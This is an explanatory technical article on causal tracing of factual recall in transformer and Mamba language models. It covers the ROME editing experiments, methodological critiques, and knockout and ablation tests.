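# Causal tracing in state-space, vision-language and text-to-image diffusion models

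## How causal tracing works and what it found in transformer language models

Causal tracing is an interpretability method for finding which internal activations of a neural network carry a given piece of information. An experimenter damages the network's input so that the right output disappears, copies one activation back from an undamaged run, and checks whether the right output returns. The best-known use of the method is to study how language models recall facts. A model that reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" will usually continue with "Seattle", and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced where in the network that answer comes from.

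In GPT-style transformers, the design behind most language models, causal tracing linked factual recall to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last word of the subject. Mamba, vision-language models and image generators lack some of the parts that the original experiment relied on, or add new ones, so researchers can't run it on them unchanged.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the centre of the 2022 experiments. At every layer each token has a current vector, its hidden state, and the layer changes that vector only by adding to it:

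hidden state after layer *l* = hidden state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Self-attention moves information between positions. Its output for one token is a weighted mix of information from that token and the tokens before it. The MLP layer (the feed-forward part) processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

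The model predicts the next word directly from a single vector, the hidden state of the last token after the last layer. Anything the network computes about the Space Needle while processing the words "Space Needle" can therefore affect the prediction only if attention carries it to the last token. So it makes sense to ask at which token, as well as at which layer, the model uses a fact.

### Three runs and one subtraction

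Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the object is the answer. They run the model three times.

- The clean run processes the prompt normally and saves every activation.
- The corrupted run adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leaves the other words alone. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, enough to make the right answer much less likely.
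- The restored run starts from the damaged input again, but at one chosen token and layer it overwrites the activation with the saved clean one. Everything downstream then proceeds without further interference.

The indirect effect of the chosen activation is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run. The indirect effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Some papers divide this by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

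(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57

Zero now means that the restoration had no effect, and one means that it fully restored the answer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use the normalised form because the gap varies so much between models. The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small, and in one comparison they drop every fact with a clean probability below 0.1.

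Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects, which the experimenters average over many facts. Restoring a single hidden state is enough to produce a visible effect, because it holds everything that the layers so far have added. The output of a single MLP or attention layer is only one term in the sum that makes up the hidden state, and restoring it alone did almost nothing in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP or attention layers together. The number of layers restored at once is called the restoration window.

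### An early site and a late site

The main experiment used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Adding noise to the subject lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring hidden states recovered some of that probability at two sites. The late site is the end of the prompt in the last layers, where an effect is expected because the model's prediction comes from there. The early site is the last subject token in the early to middle layers. Restoring one hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, a little under half of the loss.

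At the early site, restoring windows of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring windows of attention layers recovered up to 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. To test whether the effect at the subject depended on the MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state there while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Hidden states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Doing the same with attention outputs produced no such change. So restoring a hidden state in a low layer helps mainly through its effect on the MLP layers above it.

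From this they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a vector that identifies the subject and output properties of that subject, and that attention in the higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

Individual prompts vary a lot around these averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the subject. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a software tool for such experiments, traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded. The early site is a region, and a trace of one prompt gives little evidence about any single layer in it.

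The role of the MLP also varies across transformers. Meng and colleagues got similar results from GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, though attention in the first layers mattered more there. Park and Jo found the early MLP site in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a weaker, more diffuse version of it in two models that fill in masked tokens step by step instead of writing from left to right. But Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early attention layers had a larger effect than the MLP layers in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. When they checked this result, severing those attention layers barely reduced the effect, but setting their outputs to zero supported the trace. Park and Jo also found that early attention contributed in their larger Qwen model,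 but its role was secondary. It is unclear whether model size explains the difference.

### Editing as a test of the trace

Causal tracing measures the effects of activations, but Meng and colleagues wanted to know about weights. They tested the weights with an edit called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a lookup table in which an input vector (the key) retrieves an output vector (the value).

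To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key *k* for the subject. This is the input to the second matrix at the last subject token, averaged over texts that put different random words before the subject. It then searches for a value *v*: an output vector that, inserted at that point, makes "Paris" the likely answer while leaving the model's general description of the subject roughly as it was. Finally it changes the matrix *W* so that *k* retrieves *v*:

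*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Here *C* summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it keeps changes to other entries small. Λ is a vector proportional to the error *v* − *Wk*. The added term is one column times one row, which is why the update is called "rank one".

If a middle MLP layer maps the subject to its properties, rewriting one entry should change the fact however a prompt words it and leave similar subjects alone. In tests on 7,500 invented facts, the edited GPT-2 XL rated the new answer more likely than the original in essentially every case and in 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, it rated the correct answer more likely 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, near the peak of the trace. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation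 that middle MLP layers map subjects to their properties.

That match is between averages across facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts individually, all of which GPT-J completes correctly. Edits at layer 6 did not work better for facts that traced more strongly to that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 there and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

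Hase and colleagues found that the layer identified by causal tracing does not predict the best layer to edit. ROME's scores left little variation for tracing to predict, since they were above 96% at every layer tried except the last. But the researchers ran five versions of the editing task with four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. Across these, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

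*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a mechanism by which an edit could succeed in a layer that has no part in recalling the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction in the MLP layer's activations. That direction depends on a component that the MLP's second matrix normally discards, and the intervention had practically no effect when that component was removed. The edit activates a pathway that the unedited model was not using, and the paper argues that such pathways probably exist in almost any MLP layer between two parts of the network that communicate through the residual stream.

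Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied truthfulness rather than factual recall. Optimised edits at 16 randomly chosen attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) often worked as well as edits at the 16 heads selected by a localisation method. A successful edit at the traced location is therefore weak evidence for localisation unless the same edit does worse elsewhere.

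### Passing through is not yet being stored

Restoring an activation shows that information passes through that point, but not that the weights there store it. A hidden state at layer 15 includes what the earlier layers contributed, so restoring it restores their contributions too.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words into the answer. When both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output does not, because the neuron still receives a corrupted "Peace". Restoration finds activations that are sufficient for the answer and can miss others that are necessary, such as the head's output. The opposite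 experiment, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones disrupt the answer, would find both the head and the neuron.

Hase and colleagues make much the same distinction. They accept that tracing shows where representations carry factual information, including the importance of the last subject token, but treat the best place to intervene as a separate question.

### Noise, or a different subject

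The main alternative to corrupting a prompt with noise is to replace its subject with a comparable one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The restored run then shows which clean activations change the model's answer from "Rome" back to "Paris".

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with swapping in a different subject, using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. (Activation patching is the broader name for methods like causal tracing.) With noise, the familiar MLP peak appeared around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak no longer stood out; the peak under noise was two to five times as high, depending on the restoration window. They do not go as far as calling the noise result an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave clearer results.

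They still prefer swapping, because noise produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training and may disrupt parts of the model unrelated to the missing fact. Their evidence comes from sentences in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people receives a gift. On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the right name put 0.58 of their attention on it. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), whereas a swap kept the normal pattern with the names' roles exchanged. The results are also sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that at slightly below the original level, the model can recover the right answer unaided.

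Swapping requires a suitable replacement with the same number of tokens, which may not exist. It also detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden reveals components that encode which leader is named, but not those that encode that the answer is a country. Some studies still use noise, including those by Choe and colleagues and by Park and Jo.

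### Four choices for every new architecture

To apply causal tracing to another kind of network, researchers have to choose what to corrupt, how to corrupt it, what to restore and how to measure the output. The subject is the obvious thing to corrupt in a factual prompt, but even in text there can be several candidates. In the gift sentences, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name-copying heads when they corrupted the second mention of the giver, but found them all with almost every technique when they corrupted the first mention and the recipient. Researchers can corrupt the input with noise or a swap, and this choice affected the height of the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL.

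Researchers must choose which type of component to restore and how many layers to include in the window restored together. Restoring a larger window has a greater effect than the sum of restoring its layers separately. In GPT-2 XL, restoring five MLP layers together gave a peak 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. Such a result describes the whole group of layers. A network without separate MLP and attention layers needs a different list of components to restore.

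The choice of output measure can change which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the right answer with the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a wrong one. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead and measured logit difference, the ratio fell to 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because once corruption has pushed the probability close to zero, they can hardly lower it further. Both measures require a model that scores possible next words, so they cannot be applied to an image generator.

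## Mamba-2.8b: tracing factual recall without attention or MLP layers

Mamba is a language model that, like GPT-2 XL, reads from left to right and predicts the next word, but it has no attention layers and no separate MLP layers. An experimenter can still corrupt the subject of a prompt and measure the probability of the right answer, but has to choose different activations to restore, because the transformer result was largely a contrast between two kinds of layer that Mamba lacks. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) chose a new set of activations and traced factual recall in Mamba-2.8b, the largest Mamba model then available. They found the same two sites as in transformers, but no component that works only at the early site.

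### Inside a Mamba block

Mamba belongs to a family of recurrent networks called state-space models. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what came before, called its recurrent state. Attention keeps a separate record of every earlier token and uses all of them, so the computation it needs grows with the length of the text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, treat this as a compression problem, in which a recurrent model is efficient because its state is small, but its performance is limited by what that state retains.

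A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks, each of which counts as one layer. A block takes a token's hidden state from the layer below, *h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, and computes:

- a = W_a *h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾
- c = SiLU(convolution of a over this token and the three before it)
- s = selective state-space step applied to c, for this token and all earlier ones
- g = SiLU(W_g *h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)
- o = W_o (s ⊗ g)
- *h*⁽ˡ⁾ = *h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + o

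W_a and W_g take the same input vector, which has 2,560 numbers in Mamba-2.8b, and each expands it to 5,120. (Sharma and colleagues print the superscript ℓ in their equation for a, where they mean ℓ − 1.) SiLU is a smooth non-linear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.

The convolution is a short weighted sum over four neighbouring tokens. The state-space step has a much longer reach. Each of the 5,120 channels carries its own small recurrent state *r* through the text and updates it at every token *t*:

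*r*ₜ = Āₜ *r*ₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ *c*ₜ

*s*ₜ = Cₜ *r*ₜ

Ā sets how much of the old state survives, B̄ how much of the new input enters, and C what the block reads out. Earlier state-space models used the same values at every token. Gu and Dao's change, which they call selection, was to compute B, C and a step size Δ from the current input. Δ in turn affects Ā, which equals exp(ΔA) for a learned A. In the simplest case, with one number of state per channel, the update becomes a weighted average:

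*r*ₜ = (1 − *w*ₜ) *r*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ *c*ₜ

The weight *w*ₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. A weight near 0 leaves the state almost unchanged, as for a filler word such as "um", and a weight near 1 overwrites it with the new input.

The gate g depends only on the current token's hidden state. The block multiplies s and g elementwise (⊗), so a gate value near zero suppresses the corresponding entry of s. W_o then projects the product back down to 2,560 dimensions, and the block adds the result, o, to the residual stream.

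Within a block, other tokens can influence the current one only through s, so s plays the role that attention plays in a transformer. The MLP's counterpart is harder to identify. Gu and Dao built the block from a gated MLP, a common kind of MLP layer in which one branch multiplies another, by inserting the convolution and the state-space step into one of the two branches. Mamba therefore has the matrices of an MLP, with W_o in the place of the second matrix, but an experimenter cannot restore "the MLP output" anywhere in the block without also restoring information from other tokens.

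### Swapping the subject

Sharma and colleagues corrupt a prompt by changing its subject. For example, the clean run uses the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the corrupted run replaces Michael Jordan with Pelé, which changes the model's answer from basketball to soccer. They report the normalised indirect effect, where 1 means full recovery of "basketball".

They chose a swap over noise on the recommendation of Zhang and Nanda. The 400 facts came from Relations, a dataset that groups subjects and objects by the relation between them. The sample covered six relations:

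- the city in which a place lies
- the capital of a country
- a person's occupation
- the sport an athlete plays professionally
- the location of a company's headquarters
- the company that makes a product

For each fact, the experimenters randomly picked a second subject that has the same relation but a different answer. Both prompts therefore have the same type of answer, such as a sport or a capital, so the trace can't detect components that encode the answer's type.

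The swap also complicates comparison with the original GPT-2 XL results, because that model's MLP peak no longer stands out without noise. If Mamba showed no separate site for recall, the cause could be the architecture or the change of method. Sharma and colleagues therefore also traced a transformer of similar size, Pythia-2.8b, using the same method on facts from the same dataset.

Pythia is a good match because Gu and Dao trained Mamba with the same dataset, tokenizer and quantity of text (300 billion tokens). But Mamba-2.8b performed better on six standard tests of language understanding and commonsense reasoning, averaging 63.3% to Pythia-2.8b's 59.1%.

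Mamba-2.8b also has twice as many layers as Pythia-2.8b, with 64 blocks to Pythia's 32, though both use vectors of 2,560 numbers (Wang and Reid, 2026, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*). The difference is deliberate, since two Mamba blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer with its attention and MLP. Sharma and colleagues used a restoration window of ten layers for the components of both models, which covers 16% of Mamba's depth and 31% of Pythia's, so the Pythia traces are coarser.

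### The same two sites, without a specialised component

Restoring a single hidden state in Mamba had strong effects at the last subject token in the middle layers and at the last prompt token in the late layers. The late-layer effect is expected in any such model, but the effect at the last subject token shows that the transformer pattern carries over to Mamba.

The differences appear when the experimenters restore the parts of a block separately:

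| Restored activation | Last subject token, early to middle layers | Last prompt token, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state *h* | strong | strong |
| Block output o | strong | strong |
| State-space output s | not prominent | strong |
| Gate g | weak | weaker still |
| MLP output in Pythia-2.8b | present | absent |

The trace of o looks much like that of the hidden state. The trace of s resembles that of attention in GPT models, as its place in the block would suggest. At the end of the prompt, in late layers, s brings in information from earlier tokens. The two traces may differ only in degree, since Sharma and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that s also has a strong effect at the subject, around layers 20 and 21.

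They found no activation in Mamba with a strong effect at the early site and little effect at the late one. In Pythia, the MLP outputs showed this pattern under the same swap, so using a swap instead of noise can't by itself explain why Mamba didn't. In Mamba, the gate comes closest, with more effect at the subject than at the end of the prompt, but its effects are very weak.

The equation for o helps explain why the gate's effect is weak. Restoring g alone leaves s at its corrupted value, so the block multiplies a gate computed for Jordan by content computed for Pelé. For example, if s is 2 and g is 3 in one channel of the clean run, and both are 1 in the corrupted run, their product falls from 6 to 1. Restoring s alone raises the product to 2, and restoring g alone raises it to 3. Restoring both raises it to 6, a gain of 5, although the separate gains add up to only 3. As in the "Nobel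 Peace" circuit of Heimersheim and Nanda, a component can be essential and still have little effect by itself. Every Mamba block contains a multiplication of this kind.

The multiplication also affects how much one can conclude about W_o. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues subtract the effects of s and g from the effect of o to isolate W_o's contribution. Almost nothing remains at the late site, so s accounts for nearly all of the effect there. At the early site, a clear effect remains, stronger than the gate's, and they take this as confirmation that W_o helps mediate recall.

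That inference seems too strong. W_o is a fixed matrix, identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring s and g together at a token produces exactly the clean o. So the remainder measures how much more effect restoring s and g together has than restoring them separately, and the product in the numerical example would leave such a remainder whatever W_o contained. The result shows that recall at the subject depends on s and g in combination, but not which matrix holds the fact.

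The use of windows is another reason for caution about individual components. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares windows with single layers in LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens. With ten-layer windows, the effect was concentrated on the subject tokens, with MLP peaks at layers 0–8 and 18–25. When layers within those ranges were restored one at a time, no MLP layer had an effect above roughly 0.03, and the only large effect, about 0.23, came from attention in layer 0. Restoring MLP layers 1–8 together recovered 0.78 of the gap, and adding the layer-0 attention raised that to 0.94. The windowed trace correctly showed that the MLP layers matter as a group, but it hid the one attention layer that had a large effect alone. Mamba's results for o, s and g come from windows of the same length and could hide a single influential block in the same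 way.

### Severing the paths through a block

Restoring a hidden state shows that the vector is useful, but not which later computations use it. To identify these computations, Sharma and colleagues adapted an experiment by Meng and colleagues that held MLP outputs at their corrupted values.

The experimenters first run the Pelé prompt and save the values of s at one token in every layer. They then run the prompt again, replacing the hidden state at that token in one layer with the one from the Jordan run. Later layers would normally compute new values of s from this restored state, but the experimenters overwrite those values with the saved Pelé ones. If "basketball" regains less probability than it did without the overwriting, part of the restored state's effect passed through s at that token. They repeat the procedure for g and for o.

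Later tokens can still receive information about the subject after s is severed there, because the restored vector stays in the residual stream and higher blocks can write it into their recurrent states, from which later tokens read. The experiment measures how much further processing the vector needs at its own position.

At the last subject token, severing any of the three paths considerably reduced the effect of restoring a hidden state from a layer below about 27 or 28. Severing o reduced it most, then g, then s. The effect of restoring hidden states from higher layers depended much less on what the blocks above them did at that token. Meng and colleagues had seen a similar split between lower and higher layers in GPT-2 XL. In both models, the early layers seem to build a description of the subject at its last token, which is ready to use after a certain depth.

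The order of the three paths is less informative than it may seem, because severing o freezes everything that a block adds at that token, including the contributions of s and g. It was therefore bound to do the most damage, or close to it. Sharma and colleagues point out that severing o also blocks the other two paths, yet they still read the result as a sign that W_o is important. The result for the gate is more informative. Restoring g had almost no effect, but severing it did more damage than severing s, as one would expect if the gate is necessary but not sufficient for recall.

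Up to about layer 46, hidden states had a strong effect at the last subject token and almost none at the end of the prompt. After layer 46, the effect at the subject became negligible and the effect at the final token jumped to 1.0. This jump came with more than a quarter of the network's layers remaining, whereas an effect of 1.0 in the last layers would be unremarkable. The shift was also more abrupt than in Pythia. Together with the threshold at layers 27–28, this suggests that the description of the subject is largely complete some 18 layers before the information that decides the answer reaches the final token.

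At the final token, severing s or o clearly reduced the effect of hidden states restored in layers 47–50. The subject tokens still belong to Pelé in this run, so s at the final token can differ from its frozen value only because of the vector restored at that same token. The experiment therefore doesn't directly measure when the answer moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. A simpler test gives better evidence that it does move, because restoring clean values of s at the end of the prompt brought "basketball" back.

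None of these tests restored the recurrent state. Overwriting s changes what a block reads out at one token but not the state it carries to the next. Wang and Reid have since shown that this state holds content of its own. They used a method that translates internal activations into the words they make the model likely to produce, and looked for intermediate concepts, such as "Seattle" in a question about the country north of the Space Needle's state. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, reading the recurrent state together with the residual stream recovered such concepts better than reading the residual stream alone on all six kinds of task they tried. They didn't run a causal trace of factual recall, so the recurrent state might still show the specialised early effect that s, g and o do not.

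### Why the last subject token?

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the shared pattern comes from the task, not the architecture. A model that processes text from left to right can't identify "Michael" as the basketball player until it reaches "Jordan", the end of the subject. Identifying him there is also useful because the words that follow will concern a fact about him. The researchers expect future left-to-right models to recall facts at the same position, whatever their components.

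Models that don't process text from left to right provide a partial test of this explanation. The two masked models that Park and Jo traced also had both sites, so left-to-right processing doesn't seem necessary for the pattern. But their early site was more diffuse, as one would expect if processing order sharpens it. Dream, one of the two, also started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model, so it may have inherited Qwen's recall mechanism. The LLaDA-8B trace, where effects were almost exclusively on subject tokens, is somewhat stronger evidence against a strict version of the explanation.

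A more modest explanation that would also fit Mamba is that the model has to combine information about the subject somewhere before using it, and the subject's last token is a convenient place to do so in any network that builds up its vectors layer by layer. Tracing alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How far the result reaches

The two sites in Mamba-2.8b have the same position and order in depth as in the transformers. This match is a real finding because nothing in the architecture forces a recurrent model to assemble its knowledge of a subject at the subject's last token. In the transformers, one component recalls facts and another transports information, but Sharma and colleagues did not find this separation among the activations they restored in Mamba. They also edited facts in Mamba and blocked the flow of information between tokens, which provides some independent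 checks on the trace.

These results come from one Mamba model of one size, tested on six relations. Since transformers differ in whether early attention or the MLP layers matter more, comparing one Mamba model with one Pythia model can't establish a difference between the two families. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy et al., 2025) later covered several sizes and versions of Mamba, but used blocking experiments instead of causal tracing.

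In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined a 370-million-parameter Mamba model on sentences in which it has to work out who receives something. They found evidence of a bottleneck in layer 39, where the convolution shifted names forward by one position and the state-space part stored them. Sharma and colleagues treat the convolution and the state-space step as one unit whose output is s, so their trace could not show whether the two also do different jobs in factual recall.

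Results for the first Mamba may not hold for its successors. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied units that respond strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks. In Mamba-1, the units their probe picked out also carried the causal effect. But in Mamba-2, disabling a set of units that barely overlapped with the probe's selection had an equal or larger effect, so the effect had no unique location.

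*Mamba-3* (2026) describes the newest version of the architecture, which alternates state-space blocks with ordinary gated MLP blocks, so an experimenter can once again restore a separate MLP output. If a trace of Mamba-3 found an effect at those MLP blocks for the last subject token and none at the end of the prompt, Mamba-2.8b's lack of a specialised component would look like a consequence of fusing the two kinds of layer.

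Many current open models with recurrent layers also include attention layers. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested two of these hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let each model read a context, erased either its attention memory or its recurrent state, and then asked a question. With only the attention memory, the models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at retrieving exact items from the context. With only the recurrent state, that accuracy fell to zero, though the models still mostly answered in the language specified in the context. Retrieving an item from a context differs from recalling a fact learned in training, but if hybrids also use attention to fetch facts from the subject, the late effect found in s in Mamba-2.8b would appear in their attention layers instead.

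## Mamba: do edits and blocked information flow confirm the trace?

Sharma and colleagues checked their trace of Mamba-2.8b by editing facts into the weights and by blocking information from leaving chosen tokens. Endy and colleagues later blocked individual links between tokens in a wider range of models. The results agree well on when the last token receives the answer, but they give much weaker evidence about where Mamba stores its facts.

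### Editing through three matrices

In a Mamba block, ROME could edit any of three matrices: W_a, which feeds the convolution and the state-space step; W_g, which produces the gate; and W_o, which maps the gated state-space output to the block's output. Sharma and colleagues edited each one at every layer, using the first 2,000 examples from CounterFact, a set of invented facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. They measured whether an edit worked on the original prompt (efficacy) and on paraphrases (generalisation), and whether it left facts about similar subjects unchanged (specificity). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

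Edits through any of the three matrices scored well over a range of early to middle layers. W_o had the best overall score and the best generalisation. W_a generalised poorly in the early layers, where W_g and W_o did well. W_g's efficacy and generalisation dropped suddenly at some middle layers. Generalisation and the overall score fell after about layer 43 for both W_g and W_o.

That fall is the most useful result for checking the trace. ROME makes its change at the last subject token, so an edit can alter the answer only if higher layers carry the new information to the end of the prompt. In the trace, restoring a hidden state at the subject stopped helping after layer 46. The two interventions used different datasets but gave nearly the same limit on how late in the network the subject position matters.

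W_o's lead is harder to interpret, because W_o would probably be the easiest matrix to edit wherever Mamba's facts were stored. Sharma and colleagues connect the lead with the strong effect of the block output o in the trace. But ROME can make W_o produce any vector, and the block adds that vector straight to the residual stream. An edit to W_g can only rescale the entries of s. Since SiLU never falls below about −0.28, the gate can enlarge or shrink an entry but can reverse its sign only weakly. The effect of an edit to W_a has to pass through the convolution, SiLU and the state-space step before it reaches the gate.

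The gate results also show that editing and tracing are only loosely related. Restoring g had almost no effect in the trace, yet ROME can insert facts through W_g at many layers. Hase and colleagues had already found in GPT-J that tracing does not predict where edits work. Sharma and colleagues compared only averages across facts, so their sweep can't rule out the same problem in Mamba. The sweep shows that Mamba's early and middle layers can pass on a new fact about the subject, but it doesn't identify any one matrix or layer as where the old fact was stored.

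They also compared how Mamba and Pythia get from a subject to an answer. For each relation, such as a country's capital, they took the model's internal description of the subject and replaced the rest of the computation with a single linear function plus a constant, estimated from five examples. This function gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia-2.8b. It failed in both models on relations with many possible answers. So the two architectures look alike in this respect too, though the test gives no evidence about which component holds a fact.

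### Why a single link is hard to cut

In a transformer, an experimenter can stop one token from reading another by setting the attention between them to zero. This method, called attention knockout, shows which tokens the answer depends on and at what depth. Mamba has no attention weights to set, but its state-space step is linear once the input has fixed Ā, B̄ and C. It is therefore possible to write down exactly what an earlier token *k* contributes to the output at a later token *q*:

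C_q Ā_q Ā_{q−1} … Ā_{k+1} B̄_k c_k

Subtracting this term removes only part of the link, because c_k is not the only value that carries information about token *k*. The convolution mixes four neighbouring tokens, so the next three values of c also carry information about *k* to *q*. The SiLU after the convolution makes it difficult to work out how much of each value is due to *k*. When Sharma and colleagues subtracted only the direct term, Mamba could often still use information from the token they were trying to hide.

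They settled for mean-ablation, a less precise method that blocks what a chosen token would have passed to all later tokens, not just to one of them. At that token, they replaced *a*, the input to the convolution and state-space step, with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They did this in windows of ten layers for 700 facts from the same six relations as the trace, and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

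Blocking the subject tokens caused two dips. The first, in the early layers, is expected because the model has yet to combine the words of the subject's name. The second came at layers 43–48, after the model has built its description of the subject, so it probably occurred because that description, or the answer drawn from it, could no longer reach later tokens. In the trace, the answer reached the final token just after layer 46, and in the editing sweep, generalisation began to fall at layer 43. These boundaries are approximate because the windows span ten layers, but their agreement is the best evidence that the trace found a real transfer from the subject to the end of the prompt.

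Blocking only the last subject token produced a dip around layers 20–21. Blocking it in the very early layers did less harm, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to later layers compensating. They suggest that Mamba needs to have recognised the whole subject by layers 20–21 to start recalling facts about it. This fits their experiment with severed paths through the block, in which processing at the last subject token mattered up to about layer 27 or 28.

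Blocking the relation words (those outside the subject) in the early to middle layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to half.

Mean-ablation has side effects that complicate these results. Replacing *a* changes the output at the ablated token as well as what later tokens receive. It also changes the step size Δ, which alters how much the recurrent state retains from earlier tokens. Because the method affects every later token, Sharma and colleagues could not tell which information reaches the last token directly.

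### Zeroing one entry of an attention-like matrix

Endy and colleagues did cut individual links. They collected the factors in front of c_k in the expression above into a matrix, with one entry for each pair of tokens:

M_{q,k} = C_q Ā_q Ā_{q−1} … Ā_{k+1} B̄_k

The matrix acts as an attention pattern, and setting M_{q,k} to zero stops *q* from reading *k*. This interpretation is more direct in Mamba-2, the next version of the architecture, because its state-space step is mathematically a form of attention without the softmax. The researchers had to rewrite the layer to compute the matrix explicitly, because the standard code runs faster by not building it.

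For the first Mamba, zeroing an entry removes the same term that Sharma and colleagues had tried to subtract, so information still leaks through the convolution. Endy and colleagues argue that the simple method works anyway, because it reproduces the patterns known from transformers. That seems right for large effects, though the leak could make Mamba's dependence on the subject look smaller than it is. The leak also makes the effects of the subject and the relation harder to separate. In "Michael Jordan professionally played", both words after the name are close enough to "Jordan" for the convolution to pass them information from it, so cutting links from "professionally" also removes some information about the subject.

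The main comparison used 672 CounterFact facts that all the compared models completed correctly. The researchers blocked links into the last token across nine neighbouring layers at a time. They did this in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models with 130 million to about 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and GPT-2. They then ran similar tests on Llama 3 and Mistral models.

| Links blocked into the last token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
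|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | clear drop, later middle layers | clear drop, later middle layers | clear drop, later middle layers |
| From the relation | drop in later layers, then sharp rise | drop in later layers, then sharp rise | strong drop in the first layers, then fading |
| From the first token | little effect | little effect | clear drop |
| From the last token to itself | drop, then rise in the last layers | little effect | little effect |

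All the models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, depend on a direct link from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers. In the Mamba models, the sensitive band lies about 70% of the way through the network. In a 64-layer model, that is around layer 45, inside the range where mean-ablation had its second dip. A more precise intervention therefore supports this part of the trace in more than one Mamba model.

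The result for relation words may be compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding that Mamba needs them in the early to middle layers, although the two appear to conflict. Mean-ablation hides the relation from every later token, while the knockout hides it only from the last one. Both results make sense if Mamba first combines the relation words with one another and then passes the combined information to the last token in later layers.

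Transformers are known to depend on the first token. Softmax forces a token's attention weights to add up to one, so attention heads with no useful information to read tend to put their weight on the first token. Endy and colleagues saw this in nearly all their transformers but did not find it in Mamba. Mamba's matrix has no such constraint, which would explain the difference.

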